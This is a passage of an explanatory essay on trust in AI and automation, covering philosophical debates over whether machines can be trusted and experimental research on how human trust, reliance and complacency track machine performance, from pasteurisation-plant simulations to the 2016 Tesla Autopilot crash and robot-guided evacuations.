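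Ryan supports the claim that AI can't betray anyone with a story by another philosopher, Herman Tavani, about a future car with a robot chauffeur. In the story, Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital, but the chauffeur won't drive through a red light. Tavani feels let down but admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program didn't allow it to do anything else.

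Ryan limited the argument to AI built for specific tasks. Today's AI agents do a much wider range of work, but premises 2 and 3 concern feelings and moral responsibility, so greater ability does not by itself refute them.

Premise 5 is partly a response to Andreas Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for its actions. Ryan replies that firms must answer for the harm their products do, even when the products behave unexpectedly. If carmakers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they would probably do so and release cars sooner, making them less safe.

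Ryan is right that firms should stay responsible, but it does not follow that the word "trustworthy" lets them avoid responsibility. That is a claim about how people react to a word, and Ryan offers no experiment or survey to support it. People already talk about trusting their brakes, and they still blame the manufacturer if the brakes are defective. One could therefore accept that AI is only reliable and still see little harm in calling it trustworthy.

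### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Three well-known replies are objections to premise 1, the claim that only something with goodwill or responsibility can be trusted. None of them depends on showing that AI has feelings.

C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that one form of trust is relying on something without questioning whether it will do its job. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope. A novice depends on the same rope just as completely, and may know that modern ropes hardly ever break, but can't stop worrying. In one training method, novices climb a little way above their last anchor and jump off, over and over, until falling bores them. They already had good evidence that the rope would hold, but the practice gets them to stop questioning it.

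This kind of trust is a tendency to resist questions, so it can survive an occasional doubt. One uneven paving stone does not end a walker's trust in the ground, though an earthquake may. After surviving a head-on collision, Nguyen lost trust in other drivers. Nguyen relied on them just as much and thought no worse of their intentions, but could no longer take them for granted. A questionnaire about other drivers' goodwill would therefore not have detected the change.

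Nguyen also thinks objects can, in a sense, betray people. People feel betrayed by a failing memory because it was part of how they think and act, and they can come to depend on a car or phone in a similar way. A collapsing shelf is only annoying, but a driver whose steering fails has lost something that had worked almost like part of the body. This feeling need not be directed at the manufacturer. A climber with an old rope wants to know whether it is still sound after years of use, and can't learn that from the maker's good intentions.

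Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among others. Ryan could accept that and still say that nobody can trust a phone as they trust a friend. Whether or not "betrayal" is the right word, the unquestioning trust Nguyen describes matters for safety, because it saves attention by removing the checks that would reveal a fault. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* plotted their position every hour without checking whether the GPS receiver was still receiving satellite signals.

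### Obligations that come with a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. They argue that a machine has obligations because it has a function. A heart, for example, ought to pump blood and malfunctions if it can't, even though it has no motives and nobody blames it.

An artefact's function can come from its designers' intentions or from its history. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut well, which is part of the reason people still make them. If the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the function that comes from history.

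They illustrate this with a cancer-detection program that can't recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left them out. The program works exactly as designed. But such programs exist because they find tumours, so this one fails to meet an obligation and is less trustworthy than a program that can find the simplest ones.

The same reasoning helps to decide when a machine should explain itself. A credit-scoring system is plausibly obliged to, because applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp think that a diagnostic system may not owe patients an explanation, since few would understand it.

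Replying to critics in *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) question whether it is so strange to say that AI can betray people. John's colleagues could only predict that he would bring sandwiches, whereas a patient can expect a diagnostic program to find tumours in the stronger sense that it *ought* to find them. If betrayal differs from disappointment only in involving this stronger kind of expectation, AI can betray people too.

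The philosophers Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup object that the account is too permissive. YouTube's recommendation system might be excellent at its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that it would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as someone who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. Whether anyone should use the system is a separate moral question.

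This answer is consistent, but it leaves out much of what people want to know when they ask whether a system is trustworthy. A viewer wants to know whether the recommendations serve her interests, and a system can perform its function perfectly while serving only the company's. Baier's requirement of goodwill at least addresses whose interests count.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Fei Song (2023) keeps that requirement but applies it to the people involved, so a trustworthy AI system needs reliable technology and trustworthy people. Ryan similarly says that eBay's users rely on its algorithms but can trust the company to protect them from fraud. Kelp and Simion reply that a network may treat some groups unjustly even if everyone in it means well and the technology works. That is a good reason to examine the results of the whole system as well as its parts.

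### Trust that arises in social relations

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, holds that trust arises in social relations and depends on how others appear to us within them. According to Ryan, Coeckelbergh accepts that artefacts do not meet the strict criteria for trust, but thinks they can still appear as "quasi-others" and that people can then have "quasi-trust" in them. He therefore rejects premise 1, because he denies that the trustee must really have goodwill or responsibility.

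The view that people can trust machines as well as rely on them has some force, because people can't inspect one another's motives either. A new nurse on a ward starts working with her colleagues and seldom checks that each of them means well. She may treat a robot in much the same way if it has a settled place in the same routine.

Ryan replies that quasi-trust is misplaced trust, and that it can deceive people about what AI is and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Coeckelbergh's account is plausible as a description because it fits the evidence that people respond socially to computers. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine.

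### Trust in autonomous weapons

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) show why the distinction matters in war. One kind of trust depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, so people can have it in any artefact. A deeper kind, closer to trust between people, depends on understanding the other party's values, beliefs and dispositions. It lets a soldier anticipate what a comrade will do in a situation neither has met before.

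In their presentation *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks considered weapons that select and attack targets without an operator intervening, respond to changes in context, and plan beyond an immediate goal. Roff and Danks think soldiers need the deeper kind of trust because nobody can fully predict a weapon that makes its own plans.

If Ryan is right, that kind of trust is unavailable, because the weapon has no goodwill and no moral responsibility. Commanders would have to use it only in conditions where tests had shown how it behaves, or not use it at all. But part of what Roff and Danks ask for does not require a mind like a person's. A weapon could have a stable disposition to hold fire when it can't identify a target, and soldiers could learn this by testing it in varied conditions. For Simion and Kelp, this disposition would make the weapon more trustworthy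 if holding fire were part of its function. Whether soldiers' attitude to the weapon is called "trust" or "reliance", they need evidence of how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

### Handlers of opaque systems

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers work with opaque autonomous systems the way handlers work with military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but learns from long experience with the dog when it is likely to misbehave. Wood concludes that familiarity matters more than transparency.

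Future handlers would take part in a system's training, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when to let it act and be responsible for the outcome. They would also help investigate failures and be present for repairs.

Wood divides trust into four parts, following the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people ask whether someone is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. These qualities can conflict. One targeting system might hit enemy vehicles very reliably but take no account of civilians nearby, while another might strike less often because it is designed to spare them. Wood thinks an opaque system could earn trust in its capability, its reliability and, with some awkwardness, its ethics, but doubts that it could be sincere. Even this proposal therefore leaves a gap between trust in machines and trust in people or dogs.

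Wood acknowledges other limits to the comparison. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas an AI system may fail because of bad data or enemy interference. A fault in shared software can also affect many weapons at once. Soldiers may also become too attached to their machines. One soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, although such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests pairing each handler with the software and loading it into an expendable vehicle.

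The proposal is an argument by analogy, and Wood says further work must settle the practical details. Familiarity alone is a doubtful safeguard, since the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had years of experience with GPS. Deliberately trying to break the system is a better one, because it shows handlers failures that ordinary use would rarely reveal. They would have to repeat this after every major update.

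Wood and Ryan agree that responsibility must stay with people. Ryan is mainly concerned that developers and firms will avoid blame, while Wood makes the handler responsible for what the system does. Holding the handler responsible is fair when the handler knew the weapon's weaknesses and used it anyway. But if a weapon kills civilians because of a defect that no amount of practice would have revealed, the developers should answer for it.

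## Does trust follow a machine's performance?

In the 1980s, psychologists began testing whether people's trust follows a machine's performance. They had people run simulated factories and planted faults in the machinery. Trust usually fell when a machine failed and rose again when it worked. But in more recent experiments, people's trust hardly changed as an automated aid's advice went from always right to no better than a coin toss.

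### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray simulated a milk pasteurisation plant on a computer. Milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85°C counted as output. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk burned and was wasted. Operators controlled the heating by hand, but they could set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

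The experimenters planned the pump's faults in advance. The pump could deliver the requested rate exactly, miss it by a constant amount or vary unpredictably, and its display could be accurate or have either kind of error. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. This makes sense, because an operator who knows that a pump always delivers 10 percent too much can allow for the error by asking for less.

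A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But their trust in a machine depended disproportionately on its worst behaviour, so a long period of good performance did not fully offset a bad failure.

John Lee and Neville Moray used a similar plant, which pasteurised orange juice, to study how trust changes over time. Operators completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each. After a fault that lasted a single trial, trust fell and then recovered over several trials. When a fault continued, trust kept falling until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it. Trust did not always return to its earlier level, perhaps because operators who had taken over by hand could no longer see how well the automatic controller was working.

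### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to these ratings. Leaving out a term for random variation, it is

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1)

T(t) is trust on trial t, and T(t−1) is trust on the trial before. P is the plant's performance from 0 to 100. F is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent, respectively. The first term carries over 57 percent of the previous trial's trust, so trust changes gradually. The last term is positive because the previous trust rating already reflects the previous fault. Without this term, the equation would exaggerate how long the fault's effect lasts. Adding trust ratings from two or three trials back did not improve the fit.

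Suppose that performance has been steady at 70 with no faults, which gives trust of 7.97. On trial 1 a fault with code 2 appears and performance drops to 60. Trust is then

(0.570 × 7.97) + (0.062 × 60) − (0.013 × 70) − (0.740 × 2) = 5.87

The table continues the calculation for a fault that disappears after trial 1 and for one that stays.

| Trial | Trust if the fault lasts one trial | Trust if the fault continues |
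|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |

After the brief fault, most of the lost trust returns on the next trial and the rest comes back slowly. If the fault continues, trust settles at about 4.8. If the operator then learns to work around the fault and gets performance back to 70, trust rises to about 5.9. She still trusts the plant less than before the fault, which is reasonable, since it now performs as well as it used to only with her help.

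In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023), Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities. They add that the equation may apply only to this experiment. It can't hold for every level of performance, because with no faults and steady performance of 100 it gives trust of 11.4 on a ten-point scale. The equation is best read as a summary of how quickly trust changed in one plant.

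Later studies have found a similar pattern in other settings. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* lists three properties that Yang and colleagues identified in how trust changes over time. Trust at one moment depends strongly on trust just before it, failures reduce trust more than successes raise it, and trust becomes more stable as people gain experience with a system. The equation includes the first property but not the third, because its weights are the same on trial 60 as on trial 2.

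### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still prefer to do the job herself if she thinks she is better at it. John Lee tested this in four experiments for his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators rated their trust in a plant's three automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand. They tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

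A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. Trust explains only part of this, because the model also included how much the operator had used automatic control before, and it is easy to predict what people will do when they keep the same setting. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation.

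*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models when people switch between automation and manual control. It defines an operator's preference for automation as trust minus self-confidence. In the model, she switches to manual control only when this preference falls below a negative threshold, and returns to automation only when it rises above a positive one. Between the thresholds, she keeps using whichever mode she is already in.

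Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 1, that the threshold is 0.27 as in Gao and Lee's simulations, and that preference moves halfway towards the true difference in capability at each step. An operator with a capability of 0.6 is using a controller with a capability of 0.9, so her preference is 0.3. If the controller's capability drops to 0.5, she would do better by hand. But her preference falls only towards −0.1 and never reaches −0.27, so she keeps using the controller. If its capability drops to 0.2 instead, her preference falls from 0.3 to −0.05, then −0.23, then −0.31, and she takes over at the third step. If an engineer then restores it to 0.7, her preference rises only towards 0.1, so she stays with manual control even though the controller is better than she is again.

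Reliance can therefore lag behind performance whether the machine gets better or worse, even if the operator sees its capability perfectly, and in practice she often can't. She can watch a radar display without acting on it, but she has to switch on an automatic pump controller to learn how well it works. Gao and Lee's model allows for this difference, which helps explain why one operator might return to a repaired machine and another might never find out that it works.

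Gao and Lee compared their model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a later version of the juice plant. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in reliance across the four conditions. Gao and Lee had chosen some of the model's settings to fit the same data, so the result shows that the model can describe such behaviour but is not an independent test of its predictions. The experiment also found that operators' trust was better calibrated when they heard sounds linked to the state of the plant than when they heard irrelevant noise, which designers can apply directly.

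Self-confidence can be wrong too. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city were more confident of finding the way themselves. Their stronger reaction to errors was probably sensible, because bad directions do more harm to a driver who would have chosen a better route alone.

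### When trust does not follow reliability

Jieun Lee repeated Muir and Moray's experiment with 12 male students in Japan for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Three let the plant crash, which left nine to analyse. Muir and Moray had found that errors in both the pump and its display affected trust, but in Lee's experiment only the display had a significant effect. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with an unpredictable one.

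The plant that operators trusted most, at 85, had a pump that varied unpredictably, but its display reported the pump's rate accurately. The variation was small, with a standard deviation of 2 percent of the target, so operators may hardly have noticed it. They may have judged the pump mainly by the numbers on the screen. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers also had to judge their system by its display, because that was the part they could see.

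The correlation between trust and the operators' scores was only 0.18, which means that they shared about 3 percent of their variation. This probably understates how closely trust can follow performance. The average score was over 90 percent, so scores varied little, and a skilled operator could get a high score even with a bad pump. Trust correlated more strongly, at 0.31, with the share of time that operators left the pump on automatic.

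The replication also contradicted Muir and Moray's finding that trust begins with faith. Dependability best predicted the operators' trust from their first use of the automatic pump. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) likewise report that faith was not the best predictor.

Two online experiments provide stronger evidence that trust can fail to follow reliability. In both, people judged whether an image had more blue or more orange in it, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid gave advice, and over 300 trials its reliability either rose from 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 100 percent or fell from 100 to 50 percent.

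Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed the results of 80 people in two groups who used an aid whose reliability varied. Average trust did not change significantly in either group. As reliability changed, people switched their own answer to match the aid's slightly more often in one group and slightly less often in the other, by an estimated two or three percentage points for every ten-point change in reliability. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover how good the aid was.

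Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, ran a similar experiment with another 80 people, but this time showed them the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not change significantly as the aid got better or worse. People who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, and their accuracy fell sharply as it deteriorated, which suggests that they kept following its advice.

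This is hard to reconcile with Lee and Moray's pasteurisation experiments. The faults in those experiments appeared suddenly and disrupted a process the operator was trying to control, whereas the aid's reliability changed by ten points every 50 trials. Someone who isn't counting may not notice that an aid's errors have risen from five in 50 to ten. Participants in the aid study had also signed up online for a dull task and may have paid little attention to the question about trust. Either explanation would make the result less applicable to pilots or plant operators, but it may still apply to everyday software, which many people use with about as little attention.

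Other studies also find that first impressions last. Lee and See report that if a machine starts out unreliable, trust and reliance stay lower even after it improves, and that trust holds up better if reliability starts high and then declines. If a company releases a poor version early, people may therefore continue to reject the better version that replaces it. Estimates of the reliability below which trust drops steeply range from 60 to 90 percent, depending on the system and the setting.

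Rare failures in an otherwise reliable machine do less lasting damage to trust. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) studied drivers in a simulated automated car that sometimes asked them to take over. A takeover request reduced trust only briefly, and trust continued to grow with error-free driving.

### The machine, the person and the situation

In 2011 Peter Hancock and colleagues combined the research on trust in robots in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. In the ten studies with correlations, trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with a robot's performance, but only 0.03 with its other attributes, such as its appearance, 0.09 with characteristics of the person and 0.11 with the environment. In the eleven studies with experimental comparisons, the factors that researchers varied changed trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

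Performance was the best predictor of trust, but with a correlation of 0.34, it accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation. The low figures for people and environments are uncertain because they come from few studies. In 2023, Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues combined 65 articles on trust in AI and found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all helped predict trust.

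Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed a way to organise these influences in 2015, after reviewing research published between 2002 and 2013. They divided trust into three layers:

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines. It varies with age, culture, gender and personality.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the workload, and the person's mood and self-confidence.
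- **Learned trust** comes from what the person knows about a system. Part of it exists before first use, from the system's reputation or from experience with similar ones, and the rest develops through use.

Only the last part of learned trust responds directly to how a machine performs while a person uses it. Even that part depends on more than the number of errors. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note that operators lose more trust in a machine that fails at an easy task than in one that fails at a hard one, as if tasks that are hard for people were also hard for machines.

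In Jieun Lee's results, average trust in the nine versions of the plant ranged from 73 to 85, a difference of 12 points. Within a single version, the standard deviation of the ratings was between 13 and 20 points. Trust therefore depended at least as much on the person giving the rating as on the pump's faults. Three operators ran the pump only by hand and three ran it only on automatic, although all six had the same training and equipment.

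### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In research on forecasting, seeing a machine's record has sometimes led people away from the better choice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five studies in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, often themselves. In some of the studies they predicted MBA students' performance from their applications, and in others they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Participants first saw forecasts being made by the model, the person, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus.

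Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion, and argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. In a later paper, they found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

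Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found what looks like the opposite in six experiments published in 2019. In the first, 202 people estimated someone's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved 45 percent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 percent if they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 160 pounds and was advised 180 would end up at 169 if told the source was an algorithm, and at 166 if told it was people. Logg and colleagues called this effect algorithm appreciation.

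The two results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and Logg's participants had not seen any. The studies also differed in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Both findings fit John Lee's comparison between trust and self-confidence. People may trust an algorithm more than a stranger and still trust themselves more than the algorithm.

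Lee and See had already described a similar finding by Dzindolet and colleagues. People said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids in practice.

Newer experiments with AI advisers support parts of this account. Han and Ko found that people slightly preferred the AI at first but lost considerable trust in it after one error. But Rieger, Manzey and colleagues found that people reacted in much the same way when human experts failed, so the harsher reaction to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues described may not be general.

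An algorithm's error is useful evidence about it, so trusting it somewhat less afterwards can be reasonable. But it is a mistake to compare the algorithm with perfection when the alternative is a person who makes larger errors. If a model's forecasts are wrong by 10 points on average and a person's by 15, the model will probably be somewhat wrong every time, but the person is still the worse choice.

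### Pilots and the automatic pull-up

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it calculates that a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness in a hard turn.

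F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and a sudden, unneeded pull-up could spoil an attack or endanger a nearby aircraft. The engineers therefore designed the system to wait until almost the last moment when it could still prevent a crash. A pilot who is awake and aware of the ground should normally have pulled up by then. This makes unwanted activations rare, but it also means most pilots never see the system work, so they can't build trust trial by trial as Lee and Moray's operators did.

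In 2017 Nhut Ho and colleagues published interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. The pilots generally accepted the system, and the researchers judged their trust to be appropriate. Pilots based their trust partly on the lives the system had saved, though almost none of them had been saved by it themselves. They also kept what Ho and colleagues called a healthy scepticism. When the system malfunctioned, pilots tended to blame the hardware, which seems to have protected their trust in the system's design.

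People in the pasteurisation plant reacted similarly, tolerating faults they could understand. Lee and See cite an experiment by Victor Riley in which people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. A pilot who learns that a failed sensor caused an unwanted pull-up can treat the problem as one that a repair will fix. But if she wrongly blamed the hardware for a software fault, she would go on trusting a system that will fail again.

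Interviews can't show how much a single unwanted activation reduces trust, and pilots may be reluctant to criticise equipment that has saved their colleagues. Still, the case shows that people can trust a machine because of a good record they have never observed themselves. The laboratory experiments show that people easily miss changes in a record they can see. Trust seems to follow striking failures and well-known successes fairly closely, but gradual changes in the error rate poorly, if at all. Pilots and operators who need to know about a gradual change will probably have to learn of it from someone who counts the errors.

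## Why people ignore warnings and stop checking

People often ignore alarms that work as intended, and they stop checking machines that they know can fail. A simple explanation is that most alarms are false and most checks find nothing. The usual explanation, that people trust the alarm too little and the machine too much, is more complicated.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a danger occurs in 1 case in 1,000. An alarm catches 99 percent of dangers and sounds in 2 percent of safe cases. The table shows what happens in 100,000 cases.

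| | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 5 percent. Safe cases so outnumber dangerous ones that even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every danger would add only one real alarm. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

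An operator who investigates 20 of these alarms will find about one danger, so she isn't necessarily careless if she responds slowly to the next. On average, responding is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents when the danger is real is more than about 21 times the burden of responding. A hospital fire alarm easily meets this condition, but a warning about a minor fault may not.

With a given sensor, designers can usually reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which makes the alarm miss more dangers. They often choose a low threshold because a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. However, operators may deal with fewer dangers overall if the extra false alarms lead them to ignore warnings. If they act on half the alarms from a system that catches 99 percent of dangers, they deal with about 50 percent of the dangers. If they act on 90 percent of the alarms from a system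 that catches 90 percent, they deal with 81 percent.

### Acting on an alarm and relaxing when it is silent

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, study two responses to alarms. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alarm calls for. Reliance, in a narrower sense than usual, is the tendency to take no action while the alarm is silent. An operator using the alarm in the table has reason to doubt it when it sounds but almost none when it is silent, because only one silent case in about 98,000 is dangerous. In principle, false alarms should therefore reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

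Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people respond this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. This failure occurred in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 safe trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

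Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm often missed failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, about as fast as those with the perfect alarm. Students who had many false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real one, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no alarm. The students with many false alarms were probably slower because they looked at the gauge again before they pressed the key.

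Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students tracked the target before any alarm or failure. Poor tracking suggested that they were watching the gauge instead. Students whose alarm missed failures tracked poorly, which was sensible because they had to find most failures themselves. But students with many false alarms tracked at least as poorly, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Rice and McCarley found the same pattern in 2011.

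Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people conclude that the whole system is bad. The students came to distrust the alarm's silence as well as its sound, which is an example of low functional specificity. More than half of the alarms in this group were real, a far better proportion than in the table, yet these students found failures less accurately than students with no alarm. Failures occurred in half the trials, and the size of the effect may be different outside the laboratory, where failures are much rarer.

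### Complacency and automation bias

The students also accepted 35 percent of the false alarms, although the gauge showed that nothing was wrong. Some may have misread the gauge, but others may have shown automation bias, which *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) defines as a tendency to defer to a machine when other information conflicts with it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes such apparent over-reliance as a recognised cause of bad outcomes when computers support decisions.

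Complacency is a failure to look for such information because a person assumes, without good reason, that all is well. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers showed both problems when they failed to check their position and then disregarded the lookouts' reports.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In its two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 people. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. They knew the system was not completely reliable and that they had to deal with any malfunction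 it missed.

Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. For some participants, the automatic system always caught the same number, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system soon found more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed. Those with a constant system found far fewer, and the gap grew over two hours of testing. In the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automatic system off. Participants who had used a constant system then improved, but they still found fewer malfunctions than the others.

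Whether the constant system caught 14 malfunctions or only 9 made no significant difference. This is surprising, because a system that misses 7 malfunctions in ten minutes gives people frequent reminders to watch it. The researchers think people form an early opinion of a device and stop questioning it if it keeps behaving the same way. But with only 24 people in four subgroups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two levels.

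In the 1993 paper, participants who only had to watch the gauges were very efficient at finding malfunctions the system had missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for participants' attention.

### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed, but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to take over. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour and went underneath it, which sheared off the roof and killed Brown. The forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking did not activate. Brown did not react either, although investigators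 said he should have seen the trailer at least seven seconds before impact.

Brown should have had his hands on the wheel for 37 minutes of the trip but had them there for only 25 seconds, according to CleanTechnica (2017). The car gave him seven visual warnings, six of them with a sound. These warnings depended on the position of his hands, not on any danger ahead. When a driver ignores such a warning, almost always nothing happens, so he has little reason to take the next one seriously. Hands on the wheel are also an imperfect sign of attention, and the NTSB made this way of monitoring drivers a main issue in its investigation.

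The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods. Overreliance describes what Brown did, but the record of his hands on the wheel can't show whether he believed the car could handle any traffic or was just tired of supervising it. Ullrich and colleagues describe another case in which false belief played a clearer part. A Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car said the company's promotion had led him to think he had bought a self-driving car.

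### Following a robot through smoke

People also follow machines that they have just seen fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot controlled by a hidden researcher guided volunteers, most of them students, to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot performed badly on the way, for example by leading them into the wrong room and going round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the fire alarm. When the volunteers came out, all 26 followed the robot's directions to an exit at the back of the building instead of leaving through the marked doorway they had entered by.

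In one more extreme version, an experimenter told the volunteers beforehand that the robot had broken down. In another, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some people still followed it. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot's directions, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit, according to R&D World.

These results surprised the researchers because people in their earlier computer simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. They suggested that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also suggested that the volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought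 they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. If so, the volunteers were cooperating with the experimenters and may not have trusted the robot.

Later work makes the original result look less general. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual evacuation in which the robot either led people to an exit or only directed them towards another robot. Some participants had seen the robot make a mistake, and some saw a crowd running the other way.

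| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led them | Followed a robot that directed them |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

People in this experiment did respond to evidence against the robot. A previous mistake reduced the share who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points, and a crowd going the other way reduced it by 30. Virtual smoke frightens people less than real smoke, so they may have found it easier to think. Wagner, who also worked on the original study, says attempts to confirm the simulations with physical robots have had mixed results. It is therefore still uncertain how many people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire.

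### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents have made checking a routine part of many programmers' work. Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve each action by default, though users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic has published data on how people respond to these requests. It is the only source for most of the figures, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work safely with less supervision.

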